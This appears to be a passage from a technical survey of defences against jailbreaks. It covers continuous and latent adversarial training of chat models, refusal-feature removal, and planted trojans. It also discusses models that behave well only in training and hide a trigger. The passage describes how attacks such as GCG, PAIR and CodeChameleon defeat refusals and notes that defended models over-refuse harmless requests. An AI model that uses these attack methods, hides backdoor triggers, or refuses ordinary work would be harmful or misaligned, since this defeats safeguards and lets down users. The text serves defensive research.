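and trained a recurrent network, an older kind of text model, to classify the shifted vectors correctly. They also normalised the embeddings, because otherwise the network could make a shift of fixed size negligible just by learning longer vectors. A variant of the method cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. But Miyato and colleagues said that they did not intend it as a defence, since a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. Training on such vectors can still make sense as a defence if they include everything that an attacker could do with text.

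### The relaxation inequality

Let T(x) be the texts that an attacker may make out of x, let E(t) be the sequence of embeddings of a text t, and let C be a set of embedding sequences. If C contains E(t) for every t in T(x), then

$$\max_{t \in T(x)} L(E(t)) \;\le\; \sup_{z \in C} L(z)$$

where sup is the maximum, or the least upper bound if there is no maximum. The proof is short. T(x) is finite, so it contains a worst text t*. The embedding sequence E(t*) lies in C, so the right-hand side is at least L(E(t*)).

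If a defender could keep the right-hand side low, the model would resist every text in T(x), including those nobody had tried. However, training can only use the loss at the vectors its search finds. The right-hand side is an upper bound on both that loss and the loss on the worst text, but either could be higher than the other, so lowering the first may leave the second unchanged.

### An example in two dimensions

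Suppose a film-review classifier represents each word by two numbers. "Good" is at (0, 0), "decent" at (3, 0), "great" at (0, 4) and "bad" at (3.5, 1.5). An attacker may replace "good" with "decent" or "great", since the review stays positive. The classifier gives a word at (a, b) the score 4 − a − b/2 and labels it "positive" if the score is above zero. "Good" scores 4, "great" 2, "decent" 1 and "bad" −0.25, so the classifier labels all four words correctly, and the attacker can lower the score only to 1.

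| Relaxed set around "good" | Words inside it | Lowest score in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 1 | good | 2.9 |
| Ball of radius 4 | good, decent, great, bad | −0.5 |
| Triangle with corners at good, decent and great | good, decent, great | 1.0 |

The only word in the small ball is "good", and the ball's lowest score overstates the classifier's robustness. If every score were 2 points lower, the classifier would still label every point in the ball positive but would get "decent" wrong.

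The large ball contains both replacements, so the inequality applies. It also contains many points that match no word, including the one with the lowest score, at about (3.6, 1.8). The nearest word to that point is "bad", so training the classifier to label the point positive might well make it misclassify "bad", which would lower clean accuracy.

The triangle contains every permitted word but not "bad". Because the score is linear, its lowest value in the triangle is at a corner, so the relaxed attack gives the exact answer here.

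Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, built a defence on this shape, the convex hull of the permitted substitutes. They wanted a set that contains every substitute, is as small as possible and is easy to search by gradient. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors $v_j$:

$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

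The search can change the numbers $u_j$ freely without leaving the hull. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also uses gradients to search a convex hull, but widens the hull to include neighbours of neighbours.

The shape of the perturbation set seems to matter a lot. Under an attack that swaps synonyms, an undefended recurrent network classified 1.0% of film reviews correctly. Accuracy was 20.1% after training on balls, 72.5% after training on real substitutes chosen using the gradient, and 79.0% after training on hulls. These networks are not transformers, and the defences differ in other ways too. But Dong and colleagues also found that penalising mixtures of many words, which brings the search closer to real text, raised accuracy under a second attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

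### Does the radius reach another token?

Training chat models on continuous perturbations usually keeps each perturbation within a small ball around the original embedding. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small transformer. Measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. The perturbations in that work are only 0.001 to 0.002. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token and recovered the original text, even though the vectors had changed substantially.

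Xhonneux and colleagues measured the radius relative to the average embedding length and used 5% to 7.5% for the three models with 7 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the paper gives 10% in one place and 30% in another. Two embeddings of average length are within 5% of that length of each other only if they point less than three degrees apart. Few tokens are likely to be that similar, so the inequality probably fails even for a single-word replacement.

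Judging a perturbation ball by the distance between tokens can make it look weaker than it is. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out that a token swap changes one position, while an attack within the ball moves all positions at once.

### Does the search find the worst point?

A gradient search can miss the worst perturbation in a ball, just as GCG can miss the worst suffix. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends never reporting a failed attack without describing the search that produced it.

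When Xhonneux and colleagues checked their search by removing the limit on the perturbation, it made the harmful answer almost certain on every model, including the defended ones. This rules out the possibility that the defences only look strong because they spoil the gradients that the attack follows. It doesn't establish whether ten steps of the search find the worst perturbation when the limit is small. It also means that anyone who has the weights and can feed vectors into a defended model can still break it.

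### Do the vectors cover added and rewritten text?

A ball around the embeddings of a 15-token request contains only sequences of 15 vectors. Adding a suffix makes the request longer, so it lies outside the ball at any radius. Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps, but this still leaves the prompt the same length. Rewording a request usually changes its length too, along with most of its tokens.

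A defender can cover suffixes by appending k free vectors to the request and searching over their values. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses this kind of attack as a stress test, to stand in for the worst attack on text. If the vectors can take any value, they cover every k-token suffix, so the strongest attack using them is at least as strong as the worst such suffix. This upper bound may be too high to rule anything out, though. Unlimited changes to the request's own embeddings broke every model that Xhonneux and colleagues tested, and free suffix vectors may do the same.

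The inequality therefore guarantees nothing about GCG or PAIR for the balls used in practice. If training on those balls makes a model resist these attacks, it must do so for another reason.

### Continuous adversarial training step by step

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method CAT. It starts from a finished chat model and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 64 examples, with seven ordinary requests for every harmful one. Each harmful request x comes with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always the same one-line apology.
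2. For each harmful request, start from its embeddings and take ten gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, keeping the shift of each token's vector within the radius ε. The result is the perturbation δ.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed harmful requests and the unperturbed ordinary ones.
4. Update the model's weights to lower this loss.

The loss is the three-term sum given earlier, with the first two terms each weighted by one half. Xhonneux and colleagues call these the "toward" term, which moves the model towards the refusal, and the "away" term, which moves it away from the harmful answer. The third term preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests.

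The away term is a logarithm with no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already improbable answer even more improbable. In early experiments this term came to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made the away term almost flat below −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, and the toward term almost flat below 0.5, which corresponds to about 61%. R2D2 had used $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta))$ as its away term, where $f_\theta$ is again the probability that the model assigns to an answer. This version cannot fall below zero, but with continuous attacks it gave a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness.

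A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original, which sees the request without the perturbation:

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y \mid x)}$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. At that target, the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was in the original model. The loss rises again when h exceeds the target, so training does not favor a larger ratio.

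### How much computation it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to update one attack, while CAT needs 20 to compute one. Over the whole of training, R2D2 uses 165.6 million passes, CAPO 552,960 and CAT 234,000. The paper's headline saving is the factor of 299 between R2D2 and CAPO, and the same totals give a factor of 708 for CAT.

These factors are probably too high because the count assumes that R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps and updates 32 attacks in each, while *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight attacks each. With *HarmBench*'s numbers, R2D2's search would take about 10 million passes, roughly 44 times CAT's total. The gap in processor time is smaller still, a factor of about ten, since *MixAT* lists 16 hours on eight A100s for R2D2 and 6 hours 40 minutes on two for CAT.

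A tenfold saving in compute is still a good reason to prefer continuous perturbations. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on text attacks as often impractical because of the compute it requires. Some related methods perturb activations deeper inside the model, and others combine continuous and text attacks.

### Results on text attacks

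The original results date from 2024 and come from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far behind today's, so they are best treated as historical. The test used 40 harmful requests, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points. The AutoDAN attack uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a long text around the request.

| Attack success rate before → after CAT (%) | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
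| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Training included none of these text attacks. The resistance to GCG is the most striking result, because GCG's suffixes all lie outside the balls of perturbations used in training. PAIR remained a serious problem for two of the four models.

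*MixAT* repeated the training on newer models and again found that it reduced GCG's success rate more than PAIR's. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, while PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, GCG's fell from 70% to 12.5% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 65%.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, got much better results against PAIR. They trained six models with the same method, and PAIR's success rate fell on all of them, for example from 64.4% to 7.8% on Vicuna. Some of this robustness may just come from damage to the models. Mistral's replies to ordinary instructions beat those of a reference model 91% of the time before training and only 16% afterwards. But damage can't explain all of the robustness, because a Qwen model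 kept a win rate of 77% (down from 91%) while PAIR's success rate on it fell from 46.2% to 15.2%.

### Why can training on vectors protect against text?

One possible reason is that a small step in exactly the right direction does about as much harm as a large step in a roughly right one. Suppose that embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, equal lengths and random directions. Even the best of 32,000 tokens then lines up poorly with the gradient, with a cosine of about

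$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 32{,}000}{4{,}096}} \approx 0.07$$

To a first approximation, swapping in that token raises the loss as much as moving an embedding by 7% of its length along the gradient. CAT uses about that radius and perturbs every token of the request at once. A model that withstands such perturbations might therefore also withstand real swaps. This is only a plausibility argument, because real embeddings aren't random and the gradient is a poor predictor of how the loss changes over the distance between two tokens.

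The perturbations do matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but without any attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points. With a single attack step, it fell by 62.5 points on Gemma, at least as much as with the full ten steps. So the training needs perturbations in a harmful direction, but apparently not the worst ones in the ball. In earlier experiments by Miyato and colleagues, every adversarial method also gave better clean accuracy than every method that used random noise. Random noise hardly changes the loss because it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient in a space with so many dimensions.

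Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would get from just four models, all of which were versions of Gemma. The result suggests that the two kinds of robustness rise and fall together as a single model's training settings change, but it doesn't show that one can substitute for the other in general.

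Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation. They study a one-layer linear transformer that does linear regression from N examples in its prompt, as in the earlier work on short suffixes, but with an added matrix that turns inputs into embeddings. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε, while the attacker changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ. After training on a simpler loss that is never smaller than the real one, the model's error under attack is at most

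$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

where the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The bound falls as ε grows, and Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why continuous training works.

That conclusion seems too strong. For a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows. A model that always answers zero is perfectly stable under attack, and the O(1) term allows its constant error. The bound may therefore be falling because the model is approaching a constant answer, much as a chat model can look safe by refusing everything. The theory also assumes continuous inputs, which leaves out what makes text difficult. Changing a continuous input by ρ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, so a ball of that radius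 contains the embedding of every attacked input. The relaxation inequality can then apply directly, whereas with real tokens and small balls it doesn't.

Fu and Wang also tested a practical consequence of the bound by adding a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. Vicuna's win rate rose from 37% to 65%, though it became slightly less robust. A Llama 3.1 model's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. Changing the strength of the penalty had no clear effect.

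The pattern of successes and failures suggests another explanation, that CAT mainly teaches a model to keep recognising the requests it trained on when something disturbs the vectors around them. If so, CAT should work better against attacks that add text to the harmful request but leave its wording in place, such as GCG and AutoDAN, than against PAIR, which replaces the wording. In most of the experiments it does. Another attack that leaves the wording in place puts 64 examples of compliance before the request, and its success rate on Mistral fell from 100% to 0% after CAT. Hu and colleagues make a related argument that continuous training protects the neighbourhood of the training prompts, but those prompts cover only a small part of the ways to ask for something harmful. Fu and Wang's good results against PAIR count against the simplest version of this explanation.

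Some of the effect is also over-refusal. *MixAT* measured compliance on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. CAT cut compliance from 98.8% to 50.0% on Zephyr and from 98.0% to 48.4% on Llama 3. A model that refuses half of these harmless requests will probably refuse many attacks too, however it learned to refuse. Over-refusal is only a partial explanation, though, because Gemma and Mistral still answered all 40 simple harmless requests in Xhonneux and colleagues' own test after CAT.

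Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing, is a useful comparison because a model can't solve it by refusing everything. It has to carry out the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of continuous training against these attacks on a Llama 3.1 model, with ten free vectors placed in different positions. None did better than ordinary training on a fixed set of text examples. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time after continuous training, compared with 1.8% after training on the fixed examples. The result covers only one model and one training objective, and the fixed examples had left little room for improvement.

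## Can training on a model's internal states cover failures nobody has found?

Continuous adversarial training still starts from requests that the defender already has. Some failures may depend on inputs that no defender can produce, such as a true report of an event that hasn't happened yet. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested training against these failures too, using an adversary that only has to describe a situation in which the model would fail. Evan Hubinger developed this into a detailed proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019).

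### Failures that no test can trigger

The proposal aims only for acceptable behaviour on every input. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful are acceptable, but deceiving the developers is not.

Christiano's example of a hidden failure is a model that behaves badly whenever its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. When Hubinger wrote, nobody knew the factors and no computer could come close to finding them, but checking a proposed factorisation takes only one multiplication. The model could therefore recognise a trigger that no adversary could build, and the failure would appear once somebody published the factors. Hubinger's main concern is a model that behaves well only during training, since such a model would benefit from a sign of deployment that training cannot fake.

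Even failures that occur at random can escape testing. Suppose that a model fails at some fixed rate, that every rate is equally plausible at the outset, and that the model has passed n independent tests. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million successful tests, the risk of at least one failure in the next million uses would still be about 50%. A less pessimistic starting assumption would lower this figure. But the calculation also assumes that tests and real uses come from the same distribution, and the RSA-2048 model breaks that assumption.

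Hubinger calls the adversary's description a pseudo-input. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. Christiano had set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. If the model would fail anywhere, the adversary should easily find a description that covers the failure, and a good model should be able to behave acceptably under every description. The second condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that makes this model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass them.

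Instead of banning such descriptions, Hubinger weights each one by how likely it is to come true. For any description α,

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; P(\alpha)\,P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

and training penalises the model by the largest value of the right-hand side that the adversary can find. If the factors have a 20% chance of turning up after deployment, and the model would then fail with probability 90%, the penalty is 0.18. The adversary may even propose "an input on which this model fails". The second probability is then 1, and all the difficulty moves into estimating the first.

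Both estimates come from an overseer, which could be a human who consults the model. The overseer has to predict what kinds of input the model will receive and how it will behave on inputs that nobody can give it. This requires tools for reading the model's internal workings. The overseer should also treat any part of the model it cannot understand as a possible source of failure. Training can therefore succeed only if some capable model is transparent enough to satisfy the overseer, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition. Because the overseer relies on the model it is judging, a deceptive model could also corrupt its own supervision. Hubinger thinks the approach is unlikely to work without a suitable transparency method.

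### From descriptions to activations

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a version that needs no descriptions, in which the adversary changes the model's activations directly. If the RSA-2048 model contains an activation that switches it between good and bad behaviour, the adversary can change that activation without knowing the factors. The failure then shows up in the loss, and training can correct it.

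The adversary needs limits because full control of the last layer would let it make any model produce any output. Jermyn suggests keeping it out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

A reader of the proposal pointed out that a cap on the change to each activation can prevent the adversary from flipping the switch directly. Suppose the switch is an activation that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 when the factors are present, and the model misbehaves when it exceeds 5. If the adversary can change each activation by at most 1, it has to flip the switch by changing the earlier activations that feed into it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. Limiting the total length of the change across all activations avoids this problem. With a limit of 6, the adversary can change the switch alone, raising it from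 0 to 6 and triggering the misbehavior.

If the search can't find the switch, the switch adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the model to remove it, whatever the budget. A deceptive model might scramble the switch and spread it over many activations, so Jermyn thinks the method must start before a model learns to deceive. Another reader objected that the training might itself encourage scrambling.

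### The algorithm

Latent adversarial training splits the model at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns text into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Training alternates between attack and update as before, but the attack searches for a change δ to the activations, of length at most ε, that makes the model behave as badly as possible. In language models, the attack usually changes the residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Each layer adds its result to these vectors.

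In the untargeted version, any wrong output counts as bad behaviour:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to $x_i$. The targeted version also needs an undesirable answer $\tilde y_i$. The adversary looks for the change that makes this answer most likely, and the defender trains the model to give the correct answer in spite of the change:

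$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

To use the targeted version, a defender needs to know what the failure looks like but doesn't need to know which input causes it. This training could prepare a model for a new way of getting a known kind of harmful answer. It offers much less protection against a kind of harm nobody has thought of, for which the untargeted version seems the more natural choice.

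CAT, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, is close to a special case of training on internal states, with the embedding layer as the chosen layer. The argument for choosing a later layer is that text varies enormously in form, while later layers represent it more compactly, in terms of the concepts the model uses. A small change to the activations might then have the same effect as a long and complicated rewrite of the text. As with embeddings, the relaxation inequality gives a guarantee only if the region contains the activations that real attacks produce.

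### A test with planted failures

Training against unknown failures is hard to test, because the tester has to know about a failure without using that knowledge in the training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solved this by planting failures in the models. They first trained each model on poisoned data so that certain triggers caused a chosen wrong response (a trojan, or backdoor). They then trained it further on clean data while applying either untargeted latent attacks, attacks on the input, or random changes to the activations. For the language models, the input attacks changed the embeddings rather than the text, so none of the methods trained on attacked text.

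Each method's results vary with ε and with when training stops. Casper and colleagues plotted performance on clean data against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The percentages in the table are the extra improvement in this area from latent training, compared with training on input attacks.

| | Photographs | Injury filter | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50 | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters |
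| Layer changed | last one before pooling | 3 of 24 | 4 of 32 |
| Triggers planted | 4 patches, 4 natural features | 8 mislabelled texts | 8 keywords |
| Advantage on held-out attacks | 68% | 1.1% | not tested |
| Advantage on triggers | 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features | 1.0% | better on one dataset, worse on the other |

The large gains are on photographs, with ResNet-50, which is not a transformer. It was tested on 18 ways of altering an image that were not used in training. The injury filter was the same transformer that Redwood Research had used, and it was tested on held-out texts that people had written to fool Redwood's filters. There, latent training helped mostly at settings that balanced clean performance and robustness, and the overall advantage was about 1%.

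For text generation, the researchers measured how well the model forgot undesirable text. They trained Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on 10,000 desirable ones with perturbations. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmless and harmful replies, latent training achieved better trade-offs than training with embedding attacks. On a dataset from Anthropic, loss on desirable and undesirable text moved together, so no method could do much better than another. The experiment did not include jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chat model to answer harmful requests.

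The choice of layer makes these results harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one that gave good performance on clean data and good robustness. If they judged robustness by the attacks used in the final test, they chose the layer partly for its performance against those attacks. A defender facing an unknown attack could not choose a layer this way. The researchers also describe latent training as less predictable than training on inputs, sensitive to the choice of layer, and in need of more tuning.

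### Cases where training increased vulnerability

Casper and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make a model less robust to attacks it was not trained on. After they trained ResNet-50 on small pixel changes, most saved versions from most runs were less robust to the 18 held-out attacks than the model was before training. Some runs did improve robustness to these attacks, however, and an earlier study of the same attacks had also found that such training could help.

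The keywords planted in Llama 2 gave a similarly surprising result. Under some settings, further training made the model more likely to give the planted response when the keyword appeared, even though none of the training examples contained a keyword. This happened with latent attacks, embedding attacks and random perturbations. Since random perturbations had this effect too, the search for the worst perturbation can't fully explain it. Perhaps continued training on ordinary text sometimes strengthens whatever the model has already learned, including the trojan. With the same eight keywords in both datasets, latent training removed the trojans better than embedding attacks did on Anthropic's data, but less well on BeaverTails.

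A defender who tests only the attacks used in training would miss this kind of harm. Testing the model on held-out attacks before and after training would catch it, at least for failures the defender can already produce.

### Giving the adversary a target

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed the targeted version. Most of their training examples consist of a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful answer. The adversary pushes the residual stream towards the harmful answer, and the model learns to give the harmless one anyway.

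They applied this to three problems. Against jailbreaks, it outperformed R2D2, the defence that trains on GCG suffixes, with orders of magnitude less computation. It made backdoor removal more effective without requiring knowledge of the trigger. It also improved unlearning, the training of a model to lose specific knowledge, and made that knowledge harder to restore by retraining. The backdoor result looks more encouraging than the mixed results with Llama 2, possibly because the search was targeted. A targeted search is at least aimed at the right kind of failure, while an untargeted one can raise the loss in many ways unrelated to the planted response.

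Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared targeted latent training with their own method, which adjusts activations while the model runs. They tested four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and latent training reached higher peak safety on three. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the two methods were about equally safe, but the latent-trained model was markedly less useful. The comparison is not quite even, because latent training used about twice as much data. Still, the results give some outside confirmation that latent training works against jailbreaks and that it can make a model less useful.

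### Removing the signal for refusal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that different jailbreaks all work by suppressing the refusal feature, a single direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. If they are right, a defender can imitate all of these jailbreaks by removing that direction, without searching for attacks.

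To find the direction, take the average activation over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Call the result r. Removing it from an activation h gives

$$h' = h - \frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

For example, if r points along the first axis, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). During training, the model learns to refuse harmful requests even when this component is missing, so it has to rely on other signs of harm.

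The main advantage of this method is speed. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 0.24 seconds to construct one such perturbation, which takes a single forward pass. A targeted search took 0.85 seconds, with a forward and a backward pass at every step. But the method depends heavily on the claim that attacks share a mechanism. An attack that does not suppress the refusal feature, or that suppresses other features as well, may look nothing like the training examples.

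### Methods that need no target and no example attacks

Chen and colleagues argue that both approaches train on too narrow a range of failures. A targeted search pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, and removing the refusal feature tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks may instead elicit role-play, code or a reply in another language.

Their method looks for many different perturbations at once. It adds K directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ one at a time to the activations at layer 10, at every token, and records how each one shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful requests. These average shifts $c_k$ form the columns of a matrix C. The search then maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values:

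$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \lVert C\rVert_*, \qquad C = [c_1,\dots,c_K], \quad \lVert v_k\rVert_2 = 1$$

This sum is large only when the shifts are strong and different from each other. For two shifts of length 1, the singular values add up to about 1.4 (√2 and 0) if the shifts point in the same direction and 2 (1 and 1) if they are perpendicular. The objective contains no harmful answer, but with 64 directions the share of clearly harmful outputs rose from 17% to 72% within two steps of the search. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to keep its original answers to harmless ones.

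Chen and colleagues trained three models with each method and used StrongREJECT to score the models' replies to attacks. StrongREJECT measures how much a reply helps with the harmful request, so lower scores are better. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests, and CodeChameleon disguises them as programming tasks. The last row for each model gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused.

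| | Original | Targeted | Refusal feature removed | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, harmless refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3, GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3, TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3, CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
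| Llama 3, harmless refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |

All three methods worked well against GCG, but the two older ones barely affected CodeChameleon. On Mistral, too, targeted training lowered the CodeChameleon score only from 25.9 to 22.8, while the target-free method lowered it to 8.9. The improvement seems to come from training on diverse directions. In a separate experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions protected the model as well as training on all 512, and better than training on one targeted direction.

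These results call for some caution because the method's inventors ran the tests against rival methods themselves. They also compared perturbation strengths by how well the trained Qwen model resisted jailbreaks, and the main experiment used the strength that did best, 15. Although the training used no example attacks, the choice of strength may have benefited from them. The strength for Llama and Mistral was 1.5, so a good value for one model is a poor guide to the right value for another.

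*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also simulates jailbroken activations without example attacks. The method extrapolates in many directions from activations at which the model refuses a harmful request. It then trains a separate mechanism to push jailbroken activations back towards refusal while the model runs. Across three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. But anyone who has the model's weights could presumably remove this protection by running the model without the added mechanism.

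### Do unknown attacks stay inside the trained region?

All these methods assume that an attack nobody has seen will change the activations in roughly the way that training did. In one sense an attack has no alternative. The later layers read only the activations at the chosen layer, so a text attack can affect the answer only through them. If the attacked text x′ has as many tokens as the original x, then the change

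$$\delta = f(x') - f(x)$$

reproduces the attack exactly. What matters is whether δ is shorter than ε, and whether training has made the model safe at that point. Making ε large enough to include everything doesn't work, because the adversary would then win every time and the model could learn nothing. And, as with embeddings, no δ can reproduce an attack that adds tokens. The most one can hope for then is that the attack moves whatever controls refusal in a similar direction.

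Studies of known jailbreaks give this hope some support. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed seven jailbreak methods and found that the methods shift the activations of harmful requests past a boundary, beyond which models become less sensitive to harm. Assogba and colleagues selected internal features using five attacks that wrap a request in a template, and adjusting those features also protected models against attacks that reword the request entirely. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, the simulated activations covered more of the space occupied by real jailbreaks as training went on.

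But researchers chose these attacks because they were already known, and known attacks may resemble one another more than they resemble future attacks. An attacker who searches against the defended model will also tend to find weaknesses the training didn't cover. CodeChameleon is the clearest example of this risk. Perhaps its disguised requests never produce the usual refusal signal, in which case training a model to cope without that signal would prepare it poorly. The target-free results suggest that training on more varied directions can help, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors explores only straight lines around the original activations, while real jailbreaks probably form a more complicated shape.

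A direct test would be to collect held-out attacks that succeed against a defended model and measure how far each one moves the activations at the trained layer. If most of them move the activations well beyond ε, or in directions the search never produced, the central assumption is wrong for those attacks. If the activations stay inside the region, the region was suitable, but the search or the weight updates failed to make it safe. These two outcomes call for different repairs, and the attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

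Planted triggers allow an even cleaner test, because the experimenter can compute exactly which activations the trigger causes. One could check whether the latent search, without being given the trigger, ever brings out the planted response. If it never does, training has nothing to correct. This might have happened with some of the keywords in Llama 2, which were also an easier case than RSA-2048 because nobody had trained the model to hide them.

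## Can one model resist all known attacks at once?

The methods described so far mostly train on one kind of change, and each fails against some attacks. R2D2 stops GCG but not persuasive rewording, and CAT often fails against PAIR. An obvious remedy is to train on every attack on the list, but this works only if a single model can learn to resist them all.

### Average, worst case or random choice

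Let $L_i(\theta, x)$ be the loss on example x after attack i has changed it. For n attacks, Tramèr and Boneh proposed training on either the average loss or the worst one:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta,x), \qquad L_{\max} = \max_i L_i(\theta,x)$$

Both require running all n attacks on every example, so the compute needed grows in proportion to n. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this by picking one attack at random for each batch. If all attacks are equally likely to be picked, the expected loss equals the average loss over all n attacks.

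Suppose a two-class classifier faces three attacks, and training could end with either of two sets of weights. The table gives invented losses on a typical example.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| Weights 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability. Weights 1 give the right label a probability of 95% under A and B but only 20% under C, so the classifier fails whenever the attacker uses C. Weights 2 give it 55% under every attack, so the classifier is always right, but by a small margin. Averaging and random choice both favor weights 1, while worst-case training favors weights 2.

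*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared the three strategies on CIFAR-10 photographs, using four attacks. Two limit pixel changes in different ways, one slightly distorts shapes, and one shifts colours.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy over the four attacks (%) | Accuracy when the attacker picks the worst (%) | Hours |
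|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| Average | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| Random choice | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |

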